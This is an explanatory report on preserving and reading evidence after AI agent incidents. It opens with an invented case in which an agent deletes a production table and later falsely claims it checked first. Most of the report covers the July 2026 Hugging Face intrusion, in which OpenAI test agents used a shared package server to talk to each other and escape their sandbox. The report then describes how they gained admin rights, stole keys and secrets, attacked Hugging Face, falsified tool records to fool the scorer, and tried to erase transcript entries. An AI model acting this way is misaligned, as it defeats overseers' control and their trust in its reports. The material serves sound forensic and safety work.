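### Testing the ranking on an invented incident

Suppose the orders table was deleted like this. On Monday, an agent read a support ticket and saved a false note that `orders_v2` was an old test table. On Tuesday, an engineer updated the harness, and the new version defaulted to the production database when a tool call didn't specify one. On Wednesday, a planning agent told a maintenance agent to remove old test tables. The maintenance agent read the note and asked to delete `orders_v2` without specifying a database. The harness ran the command on production, where the agent's account had permission to delete tables.

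The tool returned only "1 table removed". When someone questioned the agent later, it claimed to have checked the number of rows first.

The table removes one record at a time and leaves the others intact.

| Record removed | Question that nobody can then answer reliably |
|---|---|
| Context and response | Did the model choose production, or did the harness? Did the model receive the false note? |
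| Tool results, times and identity | Which agent made the request, and did the result give it any reason to notice the mistake? |
| Database log | Which table did the command really remove, and did the same account change anything else? |
| Memory and retrieval history | Where did the false note come from, and did someone plant it? |
| Versions and changes | Why had similar jobs been harmless the week before? |
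| Permissions | Why did the database accept the command, and what else could the agent have deleted? |
| Reasoning text | Did the model mention the note as its reason? |
| Later explanation | What did the agent claim afterwards? |

Losing the context and response would harm the analysis most. The database log contains a command that names production, so without them an investigator would probably blame the model for something the harness did. The team might then rewrite the prompt and leave the harness unchanged.

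Without the memory history, the team could delete the false note but would not know about the ticket, so the agent might read the ticket again and save the same note. An investigator without the list of changes could see that the harness had filled in the database name, but not that this behaviour was new.

Losing the reasoning text matters less, because the team could replay the step with and without the note. Losing the later explanation removes no evidence of the cause. The case is invented, so it cannot prove the ranking. A simpler incident might need only two or three of these records.

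### What to save in ten minutes

Suppose a restore has to start in ten minutes and someone has already paused the agent. One person can then save the most important records in roughly this order:

1. Copy the agent's session files, memory, settings and runtime logs to another machine. Allow three minutes.
2. Export the log of requests to the model or, if there is none, start a memory snapshot of the paused machine. Allow two minutes.
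3. Export the affected system's log from shortly before the run began until now. Allow two minutes.
4. Save the account's permissions, the model name and the harness version, using screenshots if necessary. Allow one minute.
5. Ask the model provider and any affected services to preserve their records. Allow one minute, or have a second person do this at the start.
6. Write down the exact damage, the times, what the responders have changed, and what they could not save. Allow one minute.

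If the files are too large to copy in time, investigators should copy the current session and its context first, then the memory files. They can leave out the disk image and the interview with the agent.

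## How evidence fared in the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

Two companies and a team of outside researchers have published accounts of the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, so readers can follow much of the evidence from the first alerts to the final reports.

The intrusion began during an OpenAI test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit known software flaws. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone and without internet access. But they shared an internal server running Artifactory, a program that supplies software packages. Agents used the server to leave each other messages and then to reach the internet. Roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 of its production workers and downloaded four private code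 repositories. About 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model, and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol.

### The server OpenAI preserved on 5 July

Agents had been misusing the package server for weeks before the intrusion. In its August technical report, OpenAI dates the first post on the agents' improvised message board to 12 May. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board. On 26 June, agents gained administrator rights on the server, and a monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that agents were using the server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

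Heavy agent traffic then brought the server down late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found an unauthorised account, unauthorised repositories and plug-ins that could run commands. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running about five and a half hours after opening the incident. They also removed a shared credential from new research jobs and blocked the weakness the agents had used to become administrators.

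This was a good response, judged only on containment and preservation. But OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight UTC and had a new message board by that afternoon.

The responders on 27 June had identified the message board, but OpenAI writes that the board and the significance of the agents' messages "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response at the time. The company had the evidence, and some staff partly understood it, but their understanding had not reached those leaders.

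Preserving the storage kept the evidence safe but could not by itself prevent a repeat. NIST advises fixing root causes before restoring a system, but the responders had fixed only the technical weakness. The messages pointed to another cause, which replacing the server did not address. Agents were looking for ways around their limits and helping each other do it. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar behaviour, and the research model had been in training while agents were already using the first message board.

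OpenAI also had less reason to hurry than companies do in most outages. Researchers needed the package server, but no customer was waiting for the cybersecurity tests. Reading a sample of the messages before restarting the tests would have taken up some research time.

Even so, reading the messages might not have prevented the intrusion. The agents got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw, and responders who understood the messages might still have trusted their new blocks because three early attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server had failed. With hindsight, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted an earlier response, and believes that its current monitoring of reasoning text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

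It is unclear how much of the preserved storage anyone has since examined. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that switching to a new server on 6 July wiped the cache and erased every message on the old board. OpenAI could still have "preserved its storage" if it kept the old disk offline and started the new server empty, but neither report explains this. OpenAI can date some of the agents' posts from May and June to the minute, so it evidently kept some record of them, perhaps in transcripts. The outside researchers saw only one transcript from before the switch. An auditor should ask for the old storage itself and a record of who has held it since 5 July.

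### What Hugging Face could learn from its own logs

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sort its security alerts, and it cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, reports that the company closed the weaknesses that had let the agents in, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. The disclosure does not mention whether the company copied the machines before rebuilding them.

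Hugging Face had a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions. According to HiddenLayer, a security company, the reconstruction of the intrusion drew on Hugging Face's own logs and on agent logs recovered from an outside machine from which the agents had launched the attack. From this record, Hugging Face could work out the sequence of events, list the credentials the agents had touched, and separate real damage from decoys.

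On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an autonomous system had attacked it, but could not identify the model from the log, or even tell whether it was a commercial service or one that anyone can download. It also had no access to the agents' instructions. Victims usually lack this information, and only OpenAI's records could supply it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to the longer account that Hugging Face published in late July, so the two companies' accounts are not fully independent.

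### Signing material left in a readable cache

On 13 July, agents stole the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign administrator credentials. They left signing material in a part of the server's cache that was readable without logging in. On 19 July, agents running a different unreleased model in a separate test found this material and used it to regain administrator access.

Investigators would want these files because they help explain how the first agents took control, but the files also gave the next agents a working key. Responders should copy such material to restricted storage that agents can't reach, then remove the original. They also have to replace the key, because removing a file doesn't remove copies that an agent has already made.

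OpenAI did not start investigating until 19 July, so nobody at the company appears to have left the files there deliberately as evidence. The episode shows the danger of leaving a damaged system running and assuming its contents will be available later, but it is not an example of preservation causing harm.

A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's store of keys and passwords, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. At 17:11, according to OpenAI's table of events, someone deleted containers and storage volumes that agents had created. The entry does not show whether staff or agents deleted them, or whether anyone copied the contents first.

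The delay also weakened other evidence. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete its entries. Wijk and colleagues found no successful deletion and think it unlikely that agents materially altered the board, but they could not rule it out, and they had no transcripts from 19 July to check. A copy made on 13 July would have left much less doubt.

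### The credentials that linked two investigations

Agents had also used someone else's account at an outside storage service to hold stolen credentials and attack files. When OpenAI's responders found the account, they preserved the public files before removing them. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among the preserved files and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.

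Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to its own intrusion. It had also seen the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside account in its investigation. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident when it received the reply about the credentials. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

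The public files contained working credentials, so deleting them immediately would have been understandable, but it would also have removed the evidence that prompted the comparison. The companies might still have made the connection through the server name, but probably later. The match also depended on Hugging Face knowing which credentials it had replaced.

### What the repairs may have erased

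OpenAI's responders made most of their repairs on 19 and 20 July. The table compares them with the evidence they put at risk.

| Repair | Evidence at risk | What is known to survive |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages | Little, if the contents stayed in place | A copy of the main message board from 20 July |
| Removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created | Each account's settings and creation details | Some account names and times in the published timeline |
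| Terminated six sets of containers that agents had created | Contents of memory and unsaved files | Not stated |
| Reimaged compromised machines | Local logs, agents' files and remnants of deleted files | Not stated |
| Began rebuilding a cluster, a database and storage systems | Anything nobody had copied | Not stated |
| Removed files from the outside account | The public originals | Copies that responders made first |

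OpenAI may well have copied the machines before reimaging them, because CrowdStrike, a security company, assisted with the response and the published timeline is detailed. But the report explicitly mentions preserving only the old server's storage, the outside account and the models.

Some of these repairs could not wait, because agents had created connections that might have exposed internal systems to the internet, and the stolen credentials would have kept working after the tests stopped. Reimaging a machine that OpenAI had already isolated would have been less urgent, so someone judging the response should ask when OpenAI isolated each machine and whether a disk image exists.

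By 23 July, OpenAI had shut down nearly all work with the research model's family and restricted access to the weights. It found and shut down one more checkpoint on 29 July. It kept the checkpoints in restricted storage and removed the copies from their original locations. This preserved the evidence and made the models harder to misuse.

### What the outside researchers received

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI gave them access at its offices for six days over three visits.

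| Visit (2026) | Transcripts | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | A full copy of the main message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The researchers began matching messages to the agents that wrote them |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | They could trace nearly all the messages they sampled |

OpenAI had assembled the set of 285 by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. It later estimated that this set covered only about 30% of the agents' messages about the attack. Such a search is a reasonable start, but it tends to miss what investigators don't yet know about. For the last visit, OpenAI instead searched for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board.

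The fuller set changed some of the conclusions. Wijk and colleagues had thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages referred to a stage of a project. Only on the last visit did they learn that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had coordinated much of the other agents' work. They also learned on that visit that agents had falsified some of their tool records. The report would have missed both findings if the investigation had ended after the second visit, when the amount of data might have seemed sufficient.

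The transcripts included the models' raw reasoning text. A deployer could expect much less access after an incident with its own agent.

### Missing times and missing activity

The transcripts had approximate start and end times but no timestamps for individual actions. OpenAI told the researchers it could not reconstruct the timestamps within the time and computing power available. The missing timestamps made it hard to tell which agent had made a discovery and which had copied it.

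Wijk and colleagues built an approximate timeline from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example in a response from a website. They estimated when other actions happened from their position between two known times. To test the method, they hid each of about 139,000 known times in turn and predicted it from its neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But the test drew disproportionately on stretches with many known times, and the worst estimate was about nine hours off. Many of the times were known only because agents had reached the internet without permission. A harness that adds a time to every entry would make this estimation unnecessary.

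To estimate how complete their transcripts were, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had written each one.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the likely agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. For a sample of 100 messages, the 95% confidence interval for the share with an exact match is about 86% to 97%. Container resets had erased part of the missing activity, and some transcripts ended early. After a reset erased one agent's recent history, the agent read its own earlier messages on the message board, which were missing from its transcript, and reasoned that it did not remember sending them.

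The evidence has other gaps. OpenAI estimates that the copied board contains at least 95% of the agents' unauthorised communication through the package server, but agents also exchanged files elsewhere. Around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. The researchers suspect that an outside process killed them but do not know which one. It might be identifiable from the records of the system that launched and stopped the agents.

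The researchers could not query the main model either, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. So they could not use a replay to test, for example, whether the same agents would have attacked Hugging Face if their tasks had been solvable.

In experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with its production harness and system prompt. This result is encouraging, but it may not apply to the main model behind the intrusion. OpenAI does not name the model it tested, and it told the outside researchers that its own staff could not use the main model.

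### Reading the evidence with AI

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so no small team could have read them all unaided. Wijk and colleagues searched them with GPT-5.6 Sol, using roughly $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided.

Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, but are not confident that they would have caught one. They did find ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Others accepted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. When an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with an innocent-looking description, the analysis did not clearly state that this was deceptive.

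Hugging Face also used AI to analyze its logs. It first sent them to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model with publicly available weights, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the days Hugging Face would have expected, and neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company. Similar safeguards obstructed the outside researchers at OpenAI until OpenAI turned the safeguards off.

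A team that expects to investigate agents should arrange in advance for a model that can read attack logs, preferably one from a different developer than the model under investigation.

### Falsified tool records

About 7% of the transcripts contained tool records that agents had falsified. Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence in at least 96 transcripts, and they expect the true number to be somewhat higher because their search missed some cases. The falsifications they found were small, easily recognised tests. They saw no sign of agents using falsified records on a large scale, but more careful falsification would have been harder to detect.

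The agents were trying to deceive the test's automated scorer. The outside researchers and OpenAI agree that the agents' reasoning text rarely mentioned deceiving people. Agents also tried to remove earlier entries from their transcripts, but Wijk and colleagues found no case where an agent had succeeded by 13 July.

OpenAI writes that no attempt it observed to manipulate tool records "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", but the outside researchers found false results in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI presumably knew about this finding, because it had reviewed drafts of their report.

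Both statements could be accurate if the graders and monitors use a separate log that the agents could not influence. They could also be accurate if OpenAI means that the agents did not alter its logs afterwards, since an unaltered log can still contain a result that was false when it was recorded. In that case, a monitor reading the log would see the false result too, and OpenAI's statement would be much less reassuring.

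The two reports came out on the same day. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's beforehand, and their agreement with OpenAI did not cover checking its claims. OpenAI could resolve the question by stating which logs its graders and monitors read and comparing those logs with the 96 transcripts. A record made outside the agents' containers, like the process logs in Dai and colleagues' experiments, would be the best reference.

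The message board, Hugging Face's logs and the credentials from the outside account all support the finding that OpenAI's agents carried out the intrusion, so the falsified records do not cast serious doubt on the main events. Details that depend on a single agent's transcript are less certain.

### Why the agents attacked Hugging Face

The records also changed the explanation for the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the test's solutions online. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the expected answers within hours of setting up their main message board. But the agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer, and they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

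The two explanations overlap. The researchers had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer appeared to be the main motive for around 60% and solutions or records for roughly 30%. The researchers did not have time to check the classifications carefully.

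If agents wanted only the answers, OpenAI could concentrate on keeping them secret, but that would not have stopped agents that already had them. Removing impossible tasks might be better prevention, because no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

These motives could be found in the agents' reasoning text but not in Hugging Face's logs. The reasoning text was stronger evidence than usual here because the agents had also written similar things to each other and then acted accordingly.

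### The limits of the outside investigation

OpenAI and the researchers agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July, although almost all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and repairs. It also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. METR had proposed that independent investigations cover both.

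OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the researchers' report. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing else important to their conclusions, except what they mark in the text. They took no payment. They acknowledge that the report's possible effect on companies' willingness to invite outsiders in future influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

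Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes the narrow period and what OpenAI left out of its own report. OpenAI did not publish the prompt it gave the agents, any code, or the real messages its staff had shown at a security conference. Hugging Face's account is slightly shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems. The missing prompt matters because outsiders cannot judge whether the instructions contributed to the behaviour without reading them. The researchers report that the instructions told agents to use only the specified flaw.

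METR was more positive, calling the access "an excellent precedent" for independent investigations. There are good grounds for that view, because OpenAI let outsiders read unredacted transcripts during its own investigation, answered their questions, and supplied more data when they pointed out that what they had was incomplete.

But the precedent is weaker for reviewing how a company handles evidence. The researchers did not review OpenAI's decision to restart testing after 5 July, or what its responders copied before they rebuilt systems later that month. CrowdStrike helped validate key findings, but it worked for OpenAI's lawyers, and the report does not include CrowdStrike's own conclusions. A future agreement could cover evidence handling with little extra work by giving outside investigators the responders' notes and a list of everything the responders copied, changed or deleted.
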